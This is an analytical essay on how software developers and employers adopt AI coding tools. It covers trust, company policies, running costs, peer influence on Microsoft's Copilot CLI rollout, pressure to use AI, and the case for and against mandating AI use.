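Apuliasoft's first survey, in the summer of 2024, included five developers who had tried AI but did not use it for work. One had never found that AI saved enough time to make up for the time spent debugging. Another preferred Stack Overflow because it offered several opinions to compare. A third could not use AI on one client's project because the models did not know the client's programming language. Better models might change the first developer's mind, but the second would need a tool that presents alternatives.

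Distrust can also limit use without ending it. In Stack Overflow's March 2026 survey, *Domain expertise still wanted*, lack of trust in the results was the most common barrier to learning with AI for both daily users (38 percent) and weekly users (47 percent). People may use AI less because they distrust it, or lack of practice may make them more distrustful. Only 1 percent learned from AI alone, and 58 percent combined it with technical documentation.

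### What employers allow

Apuliasoft had no policy on AI when the study began. It later gave all staff access to Google's Gemini Pro, partly because it already used other Google products, but kept use voluntary. It gave more senior employees higher usage limits because managers feared that younger ones would rely on AI too much. Under the company's draft policy, developers may generate code from prompts without paying close attention to the result only for experiments and quick prototypes.

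The policy also covers how staff should review AI-assisted code. Managers had found errors in documents whose authors blamed the AI, and the chief executive replied that "regardless of the tool used, you own your work".

Larger companies can build some of their rules into the tools. According to Koshchenko and colleagues, organisations that use GitHub Copilot can stop it from reading certain files. JetBrains lets a company choose which models its staff may use and whether the tool collects detailed data, and Cursor lets a team enforce its privacy settings. These limits do not depend on every developer remembering them. The shop could stop Copilot from reading its file of payment passwords, although a developer could still paste a password into a chat.

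Staged access lets a company learn from a small group before it exposes all its code. Microsoft gave Claude Code to certain divisions and individuals from late 2025, then changed who had access as the programme developed. In the spring of 2026 it announced that most engineers would lose their licences in about a month and should move to Copilot CLI, a tool from its subsidiary GitHub.

Some employers ban the tools, at least for a time. Samsung barred staff from using chatbots such as ChatGPT on company devices in May 2023, after an employee put confidential source code into ChatGPT. A ban gives a company time to negotiate a contract and write rules, but it works less well in the long run if developers turn to personal accounts, where the employer has no contract with the provider and cannot see what they share.

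### Cost

Employees seldom pay for their AI tools, so cost mainly affects the employer's decision. Calefato and colleagues left price out of their final model for this reason. Eight of the 17 Apuliasoft respondents had agreed that the cost of the tools was acceptable, and five had disagreed.

Cost can rule out the safest way to handle confidential code. Apuliasoft wanted to protect its clients' code by running a model itself. It considered buying machines too expensive, so it spent a week testing a heavily compressed model on rented ones. The rental was on course to cost thousands of euros a month, and the model's answers were so slow and poor that developers went back to commercial services within days. Managers estimated that a full-size model would cost tens or hundreds of thousands of euros a month. At €50,000 a month, that would be about €1,100 for each of the 45 employees. The chief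 executive was frustrated that the same code already passed through online storage services without such scrutiny.

Calefato and colleagues conclude that small firms should not try to run their own models. One trial at one company is weak evidence for such a general rule, because a firm that needs only a small model for simple tasks might be able to run one. The trial does show why firms with privacy concerns often sign a contract with a provider instead of running a private system.

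Agents make costs harder to predict because providers often charge by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes, and an agent may reread the same files many times. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) warn that a large organisation can spend millions of dollars a year on tokens. They quote a *Fortune* report about a Meta employee who averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which would cost about $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. Few people use nearly that many, but the possibility makes cost, as well as technical considerations, relevant to deciding whether to give everyone unlimited access.

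### How agents spread at Microsoft

Murphy-Hill and colleagues measured adoption using Microsoft's own records, which are better evidence than any survey can provide. They studied Copilot CLI, an agent that developers run by typing commands. They used the records to identify which engineers could have used it, which ones opened it between 5 January and 29 April 2026, and which ones kept using it. They counted engineers as having kept using it if they used it on at least five of their first 14 days. They left out engineers with access to Claude Code so that everyone they compared faced the same choice.

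Colleagues' behaviour was the best predictor of who tried the agent. An engineer's odds of trying it were 216 percent higher if more than a quarter of the people under the same second-level manager had used it in the past two weeks than if none had. For example, if 2 in 100 engineers tried the agent in a given week when none of these colleagues had used it, about 6 in 100 would when more than a quarter had. An engineer whose direct manager used the agent had 82 percent higher odds of trying it.

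Whether engineers kept using the agent had more to do with how they worked than with their rank or years at the company. Those who had opened at least two pull requests a week before the rollout had 31 percent higher odds of continuing than those who had opened none. Engineers who had already used Copilot in their code editor were more likely to try the agent but had 12 to 15 percent lower odds of continuing, perhaps because they could easily return to a tool they knew.

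Coworkers' use of the agent was linked both to trying it and to continuing to use it, though Murphy-Hill and colleagues emphasize social factors in trying it and practical factors in keeping it. People with many users under the same second-level manager had 66 percent higher odds of continuing, a larger difference than the one for busy programmers.

The researchers cannot say how much of this is due to influence. Engineers in the same part of a company often do similar work, so an agent that suits one may suit the others. They may also share projects, deadlines and instructions from management. Even so, the results are a reason not to rule out the influence of colleagues on the basis of the Italian study. People may be poor judges of how much others influence them, and a manager's example may matter more at a company as large as Microsoft.

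### Pressure to use AI

Some developers may use AI because they are afraid not to. Respondents to Greif's survey worried about job loss, and the Software Freedom Conservancy describes threats of dismissal. In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 79 percent of those learning something new wanted to improve their AI skills, compared with 52 percent who were learning new coding skills. Stack Overflow attributes this to everyone hearing that they must get on board or be left behind. Developers who were simply curious would give the same answer, so the figure doesn't measure how many were afraid.

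In the same survey, 33 percent of developers were not happy at work and only 22 percent were happy. *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* (Cawley, 2026) also reports growing distrust among developers about how AI may affect their jobs. But people can be unhappy about pay, layoffs or their managers, and a question about happiness does not show whether anyone uses AI to keep a job.

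Pressure to use AI varies between companies. Of the Italian respondents who answered questions about this pressure, 94 percent said that using AI was entirely their own decision and 79 percent said their employer did not require it. Calefato and colleagues name Microsoft as a company that mandates AI use. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, write that the company encourages it, and they suggest that a manager's use of an agent may come with an explicit or unspoken instruction to do the same. An engineer who tries an agent soon after their manager does may be impressed by the results or may be following that instruction.

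### What usage figures say about value

When people are free to choose, regular use is good evidence that they find a tool worthwhile. Suppose a developer expects a benefit *B* from using AI on a task and a cost *C*, including the time spent checking. Without pressure, the developer uses it when *B* is greater than *C*. If refusing would bring a penalty that the developer values at *P*, the condition becomes

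*B* + *P* > *C*, or equally *B* > *C* − *P*.

Suppose using AI saves 12 minutes of writing but takes 20 minutes of instructing and checking, a net loss of 8 minutes. A developer with a free choice would not use it, but one willing to lose 15 minutes to avoid a manager's complaint would. That developer's usage record would look the same as that of a colleague for whom AI saves half an hour.

Counting tokens makes this worse. The Meta employee's total appeared on a dashboard that a colleague had built so that staff could compete to use the most tokens. An agent that searches through a project for hours uses more tokens than one that solves the problem right away, so its user ranks higher.

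Developers' voluntary choices are better evidence of how much they value AI. An architect at Apuliasoft pays for Cursor himself, and some participants in METR's experiments refused to work without AI even for pay. Continued use after a trial is also informative if nobody is tracking it. By these measures, many developers value AI highly, despite their complaints. But usage figures from companies with targets cannot show how many do, and even voluntary use shows only what the tools are worth to the user, who may save half an hour without counting the time a reviewer loses.

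A company can learn more by asking which tasks people stopped using AI for, and why. It can also compare usage before and after it drops a target for AI use. If usage falls sharply, people were probably using AI partly to meet the target.

### Should employers require AI use?

The best argument for a mandate is that developers must spend time learning a tool before it saves them any. If learning to use an agent well takes 20 hours and the agent then saves one hour a week, a developer recovers that time only after 20 weeks. A developer with a release due in two weeks will keep putting off the learning, even if both the developer and the employer would gain over two years. Refusals can also become outdated. The developers at Apuliasoft who rejected AI in 2024 were judging tools far weaker than the agents of late 2026.

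A common tool also has advantages, since the company needs only one contract to protect its data, and colleagues can share instructions and warn each other about typical mistakes. If the peer effects at Microsoft were partly real influence, getting a few people in each team to start could help others learn. Some mandates also carry little risk. For example, requiring an AI security scan of every change adds no generated code to the product, though someone still has to deal with false alarms.

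However, developers often know best where AI helps them, and a rule that every change must involve AI would ignore this knowledge. The shop's veteran checkout engineer may work faster without AI on the checkout but faster with it on an unfamiliar web page. The rule would also remove a useful warning, since a careful developer's refusal to use an agent on the refund code may be the first sign that the agent handles refunds badly. Enjoyment was the second-strongest predictor of continued use in the Italian survey, and Calefato and colleagues argue that imposing one tool before people have experimented would suppress that enjoyment.

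Quotas also reward developers for using AI even when no one has time to check the output. A developer who must generate half of their code with AI can meet the target most easily by accepting more suggestions and reading fewer of them. The manager would see adoption rise while more code waited for review.

None of these studies compared teams that had to use AI with similar teams that could choose, so claims about the effect of mandates still rest largely on argument. The arguments for mandates support requiring people to try the tools, giving them paid time to learn, and setting common rules for data and review. They do not support a quota, which would make sense only if AI helped with most of each developer's tasks even after counting the time everyone spends checking its output. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that early adopters merged about 24 percent more pull requests, but they leave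 open whether the extra output was worth its cost. The shop could reasonably ask every developer to spend a paid week learning to use an agent and then let the checkout engineer go back to working by hand.
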